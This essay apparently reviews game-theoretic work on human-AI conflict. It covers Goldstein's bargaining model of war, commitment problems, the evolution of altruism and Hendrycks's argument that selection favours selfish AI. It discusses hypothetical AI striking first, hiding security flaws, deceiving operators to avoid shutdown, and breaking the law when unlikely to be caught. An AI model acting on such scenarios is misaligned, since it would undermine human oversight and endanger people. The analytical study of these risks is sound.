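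These points show that the odds would be uncertain, but not that the two sides would disagree about them. If humans and AI were equally unsure, they could still settle on a split. Goldstein recognises this and gives further reasons to expect disagreement. Humans and AI may analyse evidence in very different ways, and bluffing may work better when nobody can measure an opponent's strength. People may also refuse to believe that AI could be a serious opponent. If they put their own chance of victory at 1, with a war cost of 0.1, they would offer the AI no more than 0.1.

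The last of these is a human mistake, so it doesn't support Goldstein's claim that war could break out even if both sides play their best strategies. It is also easier to remedy than private information, because an AI could correct the mistake by proving its strength. An AI whose strength lay in an undiscovered security flaw couldn't prove it without some risk, since humans might repair the flaw.

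### Promises and shifts in power

Two sides that agree about the odds of winning a war can still fail to make peace if those odds are about to change. Suppose they divide resources worth 1 in each of two rounds. Humans have a 0.8 chance of winning a war in the first round, but if there is peace, the AI grows stronger and their chance in the second round falls to 0.1. A war in the first round settles both rounds and reduces each side's payoff by 0.2. A war in the second round settles only that round and reduces each side's payoff by 0.1.

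If humans fight at once, they expect 2 × 0.8 − 0.2 = 1.4. In the first round, the AI can offer them at most everything, which is worth 1. In the second round, the AI expects 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 from war, so it will leave humans at most 0.2. The best credible bargain is therefore worth 1.2 to humans, less than they expect from fighting at once, so they attack.

| | Humans | AI | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
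| **War in the first round** | 1.4 | 0.2 | 1.6 |
| **Best believable bargain for humans** | 1.2 | 0.8 | 2.0 |
| **Humans get 0.8 in each round** | 1.6 | 0.4 | 2.0 |

Both sides would prefer the split in the last row to war. But that split gives the AI only 0.2 in the second round, when it could get 0.8 by fighting, so humans can't trust it to keep the agreement. This is called a commitment problem. Both sides know the odds and neither makes a mistake, yet they destroy 0.4 that they could have shared. War can therefore break out between rational parties even when their relation is positive-sum, meaning that both prefer some other outcome to fighting. To refute the adversarial view, a critic has to show both that the parties would gain from peace and that they could believe each other's promises.

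In this example, the humans attack, because they are losing power. Goldstein adds that an AI could foresee this and strike first. His historical cases include Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor, meant to stop Iraq from gaining nuclear weapons, and the argument that Germany went to war in 1914 before Russia could grow stronger.

The size of the shift matters. If the humans' chance fell only to 0.4, the AI would leave them up to 0.5 in the second round. The best believable bargain would then be worth 1.5, and humans would prefer it to war. Goldstein cites later work by Fearon in which bargaining can still prevent war if power shifts continuously, but he worries that AI's power will not grow continuously. More data and computing power have so far brought fairly predictable gains in accuracy, but some abilities have appeared suddenly as models grew. AI systems that improve other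 AI systems could also speed up progress, leaving humans less time to find allies, strengthen themselves or reach an agreement.

Some bargains would themselves shift power. An AI that accepts an off-switch becomes weaker, and one that wins the right to improve itself becomes stronger. Goldstein thinks compromise on such questions would be unusually difficult, since even a limited right to self-improvement shifts some power to the AI. Baliga and Sjöström call a similar problem "Ethelred's trap", after the English king who paid Danish invaders to leave him alone and so made them a bigger threat. They also report that if power rises smoothly with wealth and the recipient can keep short-term promises, a series of small deals may be better than war. Transfers of computing power to an AI might work this way, but a sudden jump in ability would end the arrangement.

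### Limits on a war

Goldstein's third concern is whether a war, once started, would be total or limited. He describes this choice as a stag hunt with the following payoffs.

| | AI fights total war | AI fights limited war |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans fight total war** | 0.1, 0.1 | 0.3, 0 |
| **Humans fight limited war** | 0, 0.3 | 0.4, 0.4 |

With these numbers, each side should hold back if it thinks the other is at least 50% likely to do the same. The economist Thomas Schelling argued that enemies coordinate in such situations through focal points, options that stand out enough that each side expects the other to choose them. For example, an army might stop at a shoreline because both sides can see that crossing the water would end any unspoken agreement. The line between nuclear and conventional weapons is a similar focal point.

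Many of these limits depend on both sides having something similar to lose. Armies have a reason to spare enemy civilians if they want the enemy to spare their own. An AI may have no civilians, cities or territory, so humans could offer it nothing equivalent in return for sparing theirs. Its data centres may also be in human cities, where humans could hardly attack them without killing their own people. Tit for tat, the strategy of treating others as they have treated you, is also difficult when one side cannot respond in kind.

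Goldstein classes missing focal points as a commitment problem. Unlike in the power shift, however, an AI in this stag hunt that expects humans to hold back does best by holding back too, so it has no reason to break its promise. The two sides need a limit both can recognise, and could perhaps agree on one in advance.

### Goldstein's remedies

Goldstein suggests remedies for these three problems. To reduce disagreement about the odds, he recommends better tests of military ability, research into how AI systems work internally, war games, and AI systems that weigh evidence much as people do. To reduce power shifts, he would limit how fast AI abilities grow and how far AI systems can improve other AI systems. To create focal points, he suggests separating civilian AI from military AI, or publishing a "price list" that matches each human city with a computing cluster. He also raises the possibility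 of giving AI systems their own territory, such as Antarctica.

Other proposals would make peace more attractive or war harder to organise. They include trade supported by property and contract rights, and a place for AI in democratic institutions, because democracies almost never fight one another. Goldstein also suggests building AI systems that think in very different ways, so that it is harder for them to act together.

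Some of these ideas would conflict. Systems that couldn't act together would have nobody to negotiate for them or hold them to a treaty. Territory might give a war clear borders, but it would also give AI resources it could use to grow stronger. Slowing the growth of AI abilities has the clearest support in the model, since humans in the two-round example keep the peace if the shift is small enough. A slower pace would also give people time to develop better measurements.

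### How likely is war?

Goldstein says an online exchange between Matthew Barnett, now at the AI startup Mechanize, and the computer engineer Wei Dai partly inspired his paper. He probably means their April 2024 argument in the comments on Leong's *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI* (2024). This Effective Altruism Forum post is about a paper in which the philosopher Leonard Dung argues that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100.

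Barnett replied that different goals don't by themselves lead to war. Economists routinely model strangers, firms and countries as if they cared nothing for one another, and these models rarely predict that war is the norm. Dai answered that scholars haven't settled what causes wars, so their theories deserve only limited deference. As an example, he imagined an AI that puts its chance of winning at 99% while humans put their own at 50%. If the total stakes were worth 1 and each side lost 0.1 by fighting, the AI would demand at least 0.89 and humans would offer at most 0.6, so no deal would be acceptable to both.

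Barnett accepted that such a war was plausible, with a probability above 10%, but he didn't think it was the default outcome. He said that people are already irrational and most of them live in peace, so he saw no reason why replacing one irrational side with a rational one should make matters worse. Dai pointed out that people have long experience of fighting each other and none of fighting AI. He thought the commitment problem was a more likely cause of war, because humans who agreed to peace couldn't know that the AI wouldn't take everything once it was stronger.

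Fearon shows that war between rational parties needs a particular cause, and Goldstein gives good reasons to think that such causes would be present. Neither gives a probability, so the theory doesn't settle whether war or peace is the default. Barnett is right that a bargain can exist however unequal the two sides are, but the weaker side's share may be tiny. He would accept a future in which humans receive less than 1% of world income, provided they have a high standard of living and AI treats them well. The bargaining model doesn't guarantee that such a small share would be enough to live on.

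The two also disagreed about altruism. Dai suggested that empathy must be part of the reason people are now relatively peaceful. Barnett objected that people presumably had empathy in 1500 too, when war was more common. Dai replied that without empathy there would have been even more wars, both then and now. These claims are compatible, since a constant amount of empathy can't explain a decline in war but could still prevent some wars in every period. If empathy does prevent wars, an AI without it would lack one cause of peace that bargaining models leave out.

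### Commitments that others can verify

Some writers expect advanced AI to solve the commitment problem, because one program could prove to another what it will do. The stronger party would often want to be able to commit itself too. In the two-round example, an AI that could bind itself to give humans 0.8 in each round would keep 0.4 in total, twice what it expects if humans attack.

*A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, 2026), from the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies conflict involving AI, describes how such commitments might work. Two AI agents, Alice and Bob, can bind themselves to bargaining procedures before they negotiate, and each procedure can depend on the other. Alice might commit to demanding everything if she can prove that Bob's procedure would eventually lead him to give in, and otherwise to insisting on at least half and fighting if they can't agree. Once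 each agent knows the other's procedure, they bargain. If their demands are compatible, they divide the resource. If their demands are incompatible, such as 50% for Alice and 70% for Bob, each follows a fallback plan, which may mean conflict.

DiGiovanni assumes that the agents' commitments are all credible and that neither agent has private information in Fearon's sense. Conflict is still possible because an agent may commit before it knows what the other has done. Alice might even refuse to learn what Bob has committed to, so that he gains nothing by committing first. Bob could do the same, and both could end up committed to incompatible demands.

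Baliga and Sjöström describe how Britain and France ran into similar trouble in the 1750s, when they sent expeditions and built forts in the Ohio River Valley to strengthen their claims. Neither government wanted war, but their forces clashed and neither found a way to back down. In one model in the survey, there is always some chance of war if commitments are easy enough to attempt, even without private information. Making commitments easier therefore won't necessarily make peace more likely. Conditional commitments could help, for instance if each agent also committed to renegotiate whenever the first demands were incompatible.

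DiGiovanni's model covers bargaining between AI systems and leaves out the choices of their human developers. He writes that humans may be unable to make the commitments involved. Humans also can't rely on an AI's commitment unless they can check it, which may require much better tools for understanding how AI systems work. An AI's opacity makes its strength hard to judge and would make its promises hard to trust as well. AI systems might therefore be able to make binding agreements with one another before they can with people.

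## How altruism evolved in humans and other animals

Many animals cooperate even though they can't make formal agreements or verify promises. Worker bees die defending the hive, vampire bats share blood with hungry neighbours, and people send money to strangers they will never meet. This cooperation evolved for several reasons, not all of which involve altruism.

### What counts as altruism

Female reindeer sometimes nurse calves that are not their own. *Evidence suggesting that reindeer mothers allonurse according to the direct reciprocity and generalized reciprocity decision rules* (2023) lists several ways such help can evolve. The helper may benefit directly, with the other's gain as a by-product (a form of mutualism). Helping may make her more likely to receive help later (reciprocity). The calf may be a relative (kin selection). Or another animal may have forced or tricked her into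 helping.

Only some of these explanations describe altruism in the biological sense, in which the helper suffers a net loss over her lifetime. A mother who nurses her sister's calf may never get help in return. A mother who nurses another's calf today and has her own nursed next week benefits overall. In mutualism, the helper has no loss to recover. None of these explanations shows whether the mother cares about the calf.

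Bees are the best evidence for sacrifice, but they make sacrifices for relatives. Cooperation also occurs between strangers, most clearly in trade and exchanges of favours, which don't require sacrifice.

### Five mechanisms

Suppose that when one individual helps another, the helper has *c* fewer offspring and the recipient has *b* more, with *c* = 1 and *b* = 3. If everyone helps, each individual gains 2 offspring, but a cheat who accepts help and gives none gains 3. If individuals meet at random, cheats always leave more offspring than helpers, so helping dies out even though everyone is worse off without it. Theorists have identified five mechanisms that can prevent this.

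The best known is kin selection. Relatedness, *r*, is the probability that two individuals share a given gene through common descent, which is 1/2 for full siblings and 1/8 for first cousins. The biologist William Hamilton showed in 1964 that selection favours helping a relative when

*rb* > *c*.

With the numbers above, selection favors helping a sibling, because 1/2 × 3 = 1.5 is more than 1. For a cousin, 1/8 × 3 is only 0.375, so selection wouldn't favor helping unless the cousin gained more than 8. *Evolution of Cooperation* (2013) explains that a sterile worker ant can pass on its genes this way, by helping its relative the queen reproduce. Relatedness measures genetic similarity above the population average, so strangers don't count as kin just because all humans share most of their DNA.

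Robert Trivers proposed direct reciprocity in 1971 to explain help between non-relatives. Let *w* be the probability that the same two individuals meet again, and suppose one of them uses tit-for-tat, which helps at the first meeting and then copies the other's previous move. A partner who also uses tit-for-tat gains *b* − *c* at each of 1 / (1 − *w*) expected meetings. A cheat gains *b* once and nothing afterwards. Cooperation is better when

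(*b* − *c*) / (1 − *w*) > *b*, or *w* > *c*/*b*.

In this example, the chance of another meeting, *w*, must be more than one in three. A chance that high makes cooperation stable once it is common, but a single reciprocator among cheats only loses by helping first. Axelrod and Hamilton pointed out in 1981 that a small cluster of reciprocators can overcome this problem. If *w* is 0.9, two reciprocators who meet gain 20 each, while a reciprocator who meets a cheat loses only 1. Reciprocators therefore do better than the cheats if more than 1 in 21 of their interactions are with one another.

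In indirect reciprocity, individuals help those known to help others. Suppose helpers refuse only those they know to be cheats, and let *q* be the probability that they know someone's reputation. A cheat still gets help from those who don't know, worth (1 − *q*)*b*, while a helper gets *b* − *c*. The helper does better than the cheat when *q* > *c*/*b*, which is again one in three.

Reputation works only if observers judge refusals correctly, because withholding help from a cheat shouldn't count against anyone. Under the norm that emerges in the evolutionary model in *Stern-Judging* (Pacheco, Santos and Chalub, 2006), helping good individuals and refusing bad ones count as good, and the reverse counts as bad. Reputation and reciprocity matter a great deal among humans. *Evidence of direct and indirect reciprocity in network-structured economic games* (2024) reports that studies find kinship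 to be an important predictor of who cooperates with whom, but that people's networks of cooperation extend well beyond their families.

Network structure can protect helpers even if individuals don't remember how others behaved. If individuals interact only with their neighbours, helpers can form clusters and benefit mainly one another. In the simplest model, where neighbours compete to fill the place of an individual that dies, selection favours helping if *b*/*c* is larger than the number of neighbours, *k*. With *b*/*c* = 3, helping can spread around a ring, where each individual has two neighbours, but not on a grid where each has four. But if individuals reproduce first and their offspring then displace a random neighbour, selection doesn't favour helping.

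The last mechanism is group selection. Cheats do better than helpers within each group, but groups of helpers grow faster and split more often, replacing other groups. In a simple model with *m* groups of at most *n* members, helping spreads if *b*/*c* > 1 + *n*/*m*. If the benefit *b* is three times the cost *c*, for example, and groups have up to 20 members, there must be more than ten groups. Many biologists regard this as another form of kin selection, since members of such groups tend to be related.

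All five mechanisms allow helping to persist because more of its benefits go to other helpers, or to carriers of the same genes, than if individuals met at random. Natural selection can therefore produce cooperation without producing a tendency to be kind to everyone.

### Axelrod's tournaments

The condition for direct reciprocity doesn't tell a player what to do against an unfamiliar opponent. To find out, Axelrod (1980) invited researchers, mainly experts in game theory, to submit programs for a computer tournament, described in *Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma*. Each of the fourteen entries, plus a program that moved at random, played 200 rounds against every other program and against a copy of itself. Tit-for-tat, the simplest entry, won with an average of 504 points per match. The runner-up averaged 500, and constant mutual cooperation would have earned 600.

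Tit-for-tat can't outscore an opponent within a match, because it never defects more often than the opponent does. It won the tournament through long stretches of mutual cooperation with most of the other programs. Axelrod thought it succeeded because it never defects first, retaliates at once, forgives as soon as the other side cooperates, and is easy to understand. The top eight programs were all "nice", meaning they were never the first to defect.

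For the second tournament, Axelrod told entrants how the first had gone and kept them from knowing when a match would end. The tournament had 63 programs and matches averaging 151 rounds, and tit-for-tat won again.

*Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* (Rapoport, Seale and Colman, 2015) uses the scores from the first tournament to decide a contest with a different format, in which the programs play in three groups of five and the group winners meet in a final. Over all possible groupings, tit-for-tat won 11% of these contests and the original runner-up won 30%. Tit-for-tat also comes last when the programs are ranked by the number of matches they won, but that ranking has little bearing on evolution, which depends on how many offspring an individual has, not whether a particular partner has fewer. It matters more that the results depended on the opponents, with two of the weaker programs largely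 determining the order of the eight nice ones.

Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, restored the surviving code and ran the second tournament 25,000 times. Tit-for-tat won about 63% of the runs, so Axelrod's result was likely but not inevitable. A more elaborate variant by Otto Borufsen won another 31%. The programs cooperated on 75% of moves, and many entrants had designed theirs with tit-for-tat in mind.

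When Knight and colleagues made 1% of moves go wrong, cooperation fell to 65% and tit-for-tat dropped out of the top ten. They also entered the original programs in a much more varied field of 272, where the best of the originals, Borufsen's, came 16th. Seven of the top eight were computer-trained programs, and the winners seem to have gained partly by exploiting weak opponents. The winners still cooperated on more than 70% of moves, so cooperation held up better than tit-for-tat did.

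### Mistakes and forgiveness

Tit-for-tat does worse when players make mistakes, because it responds to an accidental defection the same way as a deliberate one. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by mistake, the other retaliates in the next round, and they then take turns defecting. With Axelrod's payoffs, each averages 2.5 points a round instead of the 3 for mutual cooperation, until another mistake changes the pattern.

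Generous tit-for-tat breaks the cycle by sometimes cooperating after a defection. In the helping game above, the best rate of forgiveness is 1 − *c*/*b*, or two defections in three. Another solution is win-stay, lose-shift, which repeats a move that scored well and switches after one that scored badly. Suppose A and B both use this strategy and are cooperating when A defects by mistake. A gets 5 and defects again, while B gets 0 and switches to defection. Both now get 1, so both switch back to cooperation. This strategy is weak against an opponent who always defects, because it cooperates with them half the time.

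### Extortion

Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, showed that one player can force an unequal split. The previous three decades of research on repeated games had suggested that exploiting a partner brings only short-term gains. A player using an extortionate strategy can guarantee that its earnings above the mutual-defection payoff are, for example, three times its opponent's, whatever the opponent does.

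With Axelrod's payoffs, one way to do this is to cooperate with probability 11/13 after mutual cooperation, 1/2 after being cheated, 7/26 after cheating a cooperator, and 0 after mutual defection. Against someone who always cooperates, the extortioner cooperates in 7 rounds out of 11 on average. It averages 3.73 points per round and the victim 1.91, so their surpluses over the mutual-defection payoff of 1 are 2.73 and 0.91. A victim who always defects gets only 1, so the victim's best reply is to always cooperate, even though the extortioner takes most of the gains.

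In an evolving population, successful extortioners multiply and then meet one another. Two extortioners end up defecting against each other, so neither earns any surplus. In *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund (2012) found that extortion lasts within a single population only if the population is very small, about ten individuals or fewer in their simulations. In larger populations, extortioners can help displace defectors, but more cooperative strategies then take over.

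Stewart and Plotkin (2013), in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, identified generous strategies that replace extortionate ones. A generous player cooperates fully with cooperators and, if cooperation breaks down, accepts a larger loss than the opponent. In simulations that allowed a wide range of strategies, populations spent over 100 times longer near the most robust generous strategies than chance would predict. This generosity has a limit. In a population of 100, for every point an opponent makes a generous player lose, the opponent must lose at least about 0.51 points, or other strategies can profitably take over.

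Extortion can remain stable if extortionate players recognise their own kind and exploit only other players, according to *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything* (2012). Extortion can also work against people. In the laboratory experiments in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* (2016), volunteers played against computer programs. Extortion earned more than generosity when the game was long and the volunteers knew their opponent was a computer. More than half of the extortionate players averaged more than they would have from mutual cooperation.

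### Judging a partner's motives

All these strategies react to moves. People also ask why someone made a move, and they carry what they learn about a person from one situation to another. Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, built this ability into a simulated player called the Bayesian Reciprocator. It values its own payoff plus each other player's payoff, multiplied by its current belief that the other player has the same values:

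value to player *i* = *i*'s payoff + sum of (*j*'s payoff × *i*'s belief that *j* is of the same type).

Suppose Bob can give up 1 to give Alice 3, and he thinks there is a 50% chance she is a Reciprocator. Helping is worth 0.5 × 3 − 1 = 0.5 to him, so he helps. If Alice then acts selfishly towards him and his estimate falls to 20%, helping is worth −0.4 and he stops. The calculation has the same form as Hamilton's rule, with Bob's probability estimate in place of relatedness. But if Alice refuses to help after Bob has refused her, he considers that she may have been responding to his refusal.

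The researchers tested the Reciprocator in games whose payoffs and options changed every time. In populations of ten, it became the most common type once pairs played three or more games together. With nine games per pair, it stayed ahead of selfish players until almost 30% of actions went wrong. It also did well when players met only once but could watch each other, although selfish players took over once the error rate in what players saw reached 7.5%. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, it beat tit-for-tat, generous tit-for-tat, win-stay-lose-shift and extortion strategies under most conditions.

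Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues call the Reciprocator a "parochial cooperator" because it values the welfare only of those it believes are like itself. Their claim that nobody can fake its behaviour without adopting it is too strong, because the selfish players in their simulations maximise their payoff in each game as it comes and never cooperate now in order to exploit someone later. A patient cheat could do that. The Reciprocator would lower its opinion of the cheat after a few defections, which is soon enough in a series of small games but too late if the first defection is decisive.

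### How real concern could evolve

People seem to care about their friends even when no return is likely, which is more than the theory of reciprocity requires. One explanation is that selection acts on feelings through their effects in the situations where they usually arise. If an animal grows up mostly among relatives, affection for its companions will mostly benefit kin, even if it can't tell who its relatives are. The same affection can then extend to an adopted child or a pet. Biologists call the underlying condition assortment, meaning that individuals with similar traits meet more often than by chance.

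Concern for others can also pay because others can see it. DiGiovanni, Macé and Clifton, in *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*, use a game in which two players choose how much effort to make. A player who chooses effort *a* while the partner chooses *e* gets

*a*(*κe* + *m* − *a*),

where *m* is a constant and *κ* measures how much the partner's effort helps. Take *κ* = ½ and *m* = 12. Two selfish players each choose an effort of 8 and get 64. Now let one of them care about the other's payoff a third as much as its own. It works harder (8.73), and the selfish partner, who can see this coming, finds it worthwhile to work a little harder too (8.18).

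| | Partner is selfish | Partner cares |
|---|---|---|
| **Player is selfish** | 64.0 | 66.9 |
| **Player cares** | 64.3 | 67.5 |

The table gives the player's own material payoff. Caring is better whichever type the partner is, so selection favours it, although a selfish partner gains even more from it. In earlier work that DiGiovanni and colleagues build on, the stable degree of concern is *κ* / (2 − *κ*), which is one-third here. The concern is real in the sense that the player acts on it without calculating a return. But it benefits the player only because the partner knows about it. If the partner didn't know and stayed at 8, the caring player would get 63.6, which is less than it would get by being selfish.

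The same logic can produce spite. If each player's effort harms the other, with *κ* = −1, selection favours players who put a weight of −1/3 on the other's payoff. Both then get 13.5, whereas two selfish players would get 16 each. So kindness doesn't always evolve when players can see each other's motives, and which motive evolves depends on the games they usually play.

Caring is no longer the only stable strategy if players can commit to a fixed effort and ignore their partner's motives. DiGiovanni and colleagues add a penalty for complexity to the model. In a single game, a fixed action is simpler than working out what a partner wants, and the population settles on the selfish effort of 8. But a creature that plays many different games would need a separate fixed action for each. If the penalty for storing all of them is large enough, a general preference about others' welfare becomes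 the simpler solution, and in numerical experiments the population returns to caring or spiteful preferences.

This is a plausible account of why people have general feelings such as sympathy instead of a separate rule for every situation. It assumes that individuals can learn what others really want. DiGiovanni and colleagues acknowledge that this is a substantial assumption, because players often gain by sending false signals about their motives.

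### Kindness within groups and war between them

The economist Samuel Bowles has argued that much of human altruism evolved through war. In a hypothetical example, one group of 100 people has 80 altruists and another group of 100 has 20. Altruists have 10% fewer surviving children than others in their group because they take risks for the group. Without war, the share of altruists across both groups falls from 50% to about 48% in a generation. If the more altruistic group wins a war and replaces the other, the overall share rises to 78%, even though the share within the winning group has fallen from 80%.

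In simulations that Bowles and Jung-Kyoo Choi published in 2007, generosity towards one's own group and hostility towards outsiders evolved together, although neither would have spread alone. Bowles later compared archaeological evidence of violent deaths with reports on hunter-gatherers and concluded that ancient wars were deadly enough to have had a large effect on the evolution of altruism.

Other researchers dispute how common such wars were. The anthropologists Douglas Fry and Patrik Söderberg examined killings in 21 societies of mobile foragers and reported in 2013 that most arose from personal quarrels, family disputes and other causes they did not count as war. Migration and marriage between groups also reduce the genetic differences that the argument requires. Bowles's account is therefore plausible but unproven. If it is right, human altruism is poor evidence that competitors tend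 towards peace, because people evolved to be kind to their allies through wars with other groups. Even if it is wrong, the other mechanisms favour relatives, regular partners and people with a known reputation.

Group boundaries can change. People trade with former enemies and sometimes risk their lives for strangers. But a history of cooperation within groups doesn't by itself predict how a group will treat outsiders.

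### Bullies and other species

Living in a group protects the weak only if someone can restrain the strong. The anthropologist Christopher Boehm found that small hunter-gatherer bands often control would-be tyrants by mocking, disobeying, expelling or, in extreme cases, killing them. This works because no individual is strong enough to defeat everyone else, especially once people have weapons and can plan together. Over many generations, such punishment may have made domineering behaviour less successful.

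Punishing also puts the punisher at a disadvantage, so each member would prefer that others do it. Models of how punishment evolved usually have to include reputation, group selection or network structure to explain why anyone punishes. Where punishment does evolve, it can keep even selfish individuals cooperative, but only while the punishers together are stronger than the offender.

Human treatment of other animals shows what can happen without that restraint. Salib and Goldstein cite factory farming, which the mechanisms above help to explain. A chicken is not kin, can't return a favour or damage a farmer's reputation, and can't join with other chickens to resist. Many people feel sympathy for farm animals, so evolved concern can reach beyond the relationships that produced it, but that sympathy has so far been too weak to end factory farming.

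Cooperation between species is nevertheless common. The classic example, which Salib and Goldstein also mention, is cleaner fish. The cleaner wrasse eats parasites from the skin of larger "client" fish but prefers their protective mucus, so its interests partly conflict with theirs. Redouan Bshary and his colleagues found that clients chase a cleaner that bites them or switch to another, and that waiting clients avoid cleaners they have seen cheat. Cleaners also cheat predatory clients less often than harmless ones. The arrangement lasts because each side has something the other needs and some way to deter cheating.

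Lasting cooperation between species can be very unequal. Hilbe and colleagues simulated repeated games between hosts and the smaller organisms that live inside them. When both evolved at similar rates, neither could extort the other. When the smaller organisms evolved faster, they adapted to whatever their hosts did, and their best reply to an extortionate host was to cooperate. Extortion lasted because extortionate hosts never had to play against one another. In one simulation, the hosts took more than 90% of the surplus. Both species still did better than under mutual defection, so the relationship was positive-sum.

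The mechanisms have different requirements, and the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks doubts that these would be met between people and AI. The last column shows what each of the five basic mechanisms requires when the helper loses 1 and the recipient gains 3.

| Mechanism | What it requires | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| **Kin selection** | Relatedness | *r* above 1/3 |
| **Direct reciprocity** | Repeated meetings, and the ability to return or withhold help | *w* above 1/3 |
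| **Indirect reciprocity** | Reputation that others can learn and judge correctly | *q* above 1/3 |
| **Network structure** | Stable neighbours, and few of them | *k* below 3 |
| **Group selection** | Competition between many small groups | *n*/*m* below 2 |
| **Visible concern for others** | Motives that partners can read, in games where effort helps both sides | – |
| **Mutualism** | Mutual need | – |
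| **Enforcement** | Comparable power, held alone or through allies | – |

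## Hendrycks's argument that natural selection favours selfish AI

Evolved altruism is reassuring about AI only if AI systems would evolve it towards people. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023), who directs the Center for AI Safety, argues that they probably wouldn't. He starts with a population of AI systems that companies copy, modify and discard, and asks which kinds would spread, whereas Omohundro started with the goals a single rational machine would have.

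Hendrycks argues that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development and that it tends to produce selfish behaviour. He concludes that the most influential AI systems will probably be selfish, even if some developers succeed in building altruistic ones.

### When natural selection applies

The biologist Richard Lewontin set out three conditions for natural selection in 1970. Members of a population must differ (variation), later members must resemble earlier ones (heredity), and some variants must spread faster than others (differential reproduction). None of these conditions requires genes or living things.

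Hendrycks thinks AI development meets all the conditions for natural selection. Many AI systems already exist, and companies, armies and individual users adapt them to different purposes. Developers usually build new systems from old ones, and even a model they train from scratch reuses earlier designs and data. Customers adopt some systems and abandon others, and competitors imitate the successful ones.

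His critics accept this much, but the conditions are easy to meet. Hendrycks lists car designs, languages and musical genres as things that evolve in the same sense, and none of them threatens to displace humanity. He replies that AI systems, unlike car designs, can act on their own and might eventually manage without people. The conditions also don't determine how strong selection will be. He expects it to be strong if AI systems change quickly, come in many varieties and face intense competition.

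### Selfishness without intent

By "selfish", Hendrycks means behaviour that helps an agent spread the information it carries, often at the expense of others, whether or not the agent intends this. Male lions, for example, often kill cubs fathered by rivals because the mothers are then ready to mate sooner. A gene that made lions care for all cubs equally would soon be outcompeted, although lions know nothing about genes. Similarly, an AI that takes over someone's job counts as selfish even if it has no concept of a person.

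Under this definition, a worker bee that dies defending the hive is altruistic as an individual but "selfish" as a carrier of information, because the relatives she saves share her genes. An AI that makes sacrifices for other AI systems but none for people also counts as selfish.

This broad definition makes the second premise easier to defend but the conclusion less alarming. A program that replaces a human translator is selfish in this sense, and so is one that deceives its operators to avoid shutdown, but only the deceptive program resists human control. To conclude that people would lose control of AI, Hendrycks has to show that competition favours traits such as deception and resistance to shutdown.

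### Why competition might favour dangerous traits

Suppose one company tells its AI agent never to break the law, and another tells its agent not to get caught breaking it. The second agent can do everything the first can, and can also break the law when it seems unlikely to be caught. Hendrycks expects the second agent to perform better and competitors to copy it.

Whether an agent that breaks the law does better than one that obeys it depends on enforcement. If an offence earns 10 and the fine is 100, a 5% chance of detection makes the average fine 5, so the offence is profitable. At a 20% chance, the average fine is 20 and the law-abiding agent does better.

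An AI can also gain from being hard to switch off. A company will probably keep a system that runs much of its daily business longer than one that is easy to remove. A system might even persuade its operators that an off-switch makes it less reliable. No designer has to intend this, because systems that are hard to remove are more likely to stay in use.

Competition may also lead people to give up control knowingly. In Hendrycks's hypothetical war, military leaders believe that giving weapons more autonomy carries a 10% risk of losing control of them, while refusing means certain defeat. They may well accept the risk.

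Hendrycks argues that competition already erodes safety, and as evidence he compares Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, with later systems. Deep Blue followed explicit rules that engineers could inspect. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, and large language models learned a much wider range of skills from text. Both can do more than Deep Blue, but their developers understand less about how they work. This history shows that developers will trade transparency for performance, but not that AI has become more selfish. AlphaZero is harder to understand than Deep Blue but no more likely to resist being switched off.

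### Could AI evolve altruism towards people?

Hendrycks himself raises altruism as a possible objection to his argument. Vampire bats feed hungry companions and sterile ants work for their colony, so AI systems might also evolve to help people. In response, he asks whether the mechanisms behind such behaviour would operate between humans and AI.

Kin selection is the mechanism that most clearly fails to make AI altruistic towards people. Hendrycks states Hamilton's rule the wrong way round, saying that the ratio of cost to benefit must be greater than relatedness, when it must be smaller. His conclusion still holds, because an AI shares no genes with people, so *r* is zero and no benefit to a human could outweigh any cost to the AI. He points out that people are much more closely related to cows than to AI, yet cows have benefited little from this.

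Hendrycks adds that kin selection would make AI systems favour one another. This is plausible for copies of one model, but relatedness in kin selection means similarity above the population average, so rival models from different companies might hardly count as relatives. Kin selection would then predict loyalty within families of models and competition between families. He acknowledges in his appendix that an agent may do better by competing with agents unlike itself than by colluding with them.

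Direct reciprocity requires people to be able to return an AI's favours. Hendrycks thinks they could do so while AI is about as capable as they are, but not once it is far more capable, just as people rarely cooperate with ravens. If an AI gives up 1 unit of benefit to do a favour and people can return only 1.1, the chance of another meeting must be above 91% for the AI to gain, compared with one in three if they can return 3. If people can return less than 1, the AI loses by doing the favour however likely another meeting is.

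But greater ability could reduce what an AI gives up by helping, as well as the value of what people offer in return. If the AI gives up only 0.01 to do a favour, human help worth 0.03 is enough to bring the required chance back to one in three. Reciprocity could therefore survive even if people have little to offer. The larger threat to it is an AI strong enough to take what people have, because they could no longer withhold it.

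Indirect reciprocity depends on who observes and judges an agent's behaviour. Hendrycks expects AI systems to cooperate with one another and exclude people. That would happen if AI systems judged each other only by how they treated other AI systems. If they also refused to deal with systems that harmed people, an AI would have a reason to behave well even towards people who could do nothing for it. The theory of reputation does not determine which of these norms would develop.

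Group selection could favour AI that helps people if mixed groups of people and AI did better than groups of AI alone. Companies that employ people and use AI are such groups today, and they may well gain from AI that works well with their staff. Hendrycks worries that once people no longer add anything, AI-only groups would have the advantage, and group selection would encourage cooperation within them and hostility towards outsiders. He gives the example of chimpanzees, which help members of their own troop and attack other troops.

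The most important reason for AI to help people today is that people decide which systems to copy, so a system can spread by being useful to them. This is closer to mutualism than to altruism, and Hendrycks himself lists usefulness among the traits that selection would favour. Selection for usefulness protects people only while they control the copying and can tell useful systems from harmful ones.

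### Morality, law and coalitions

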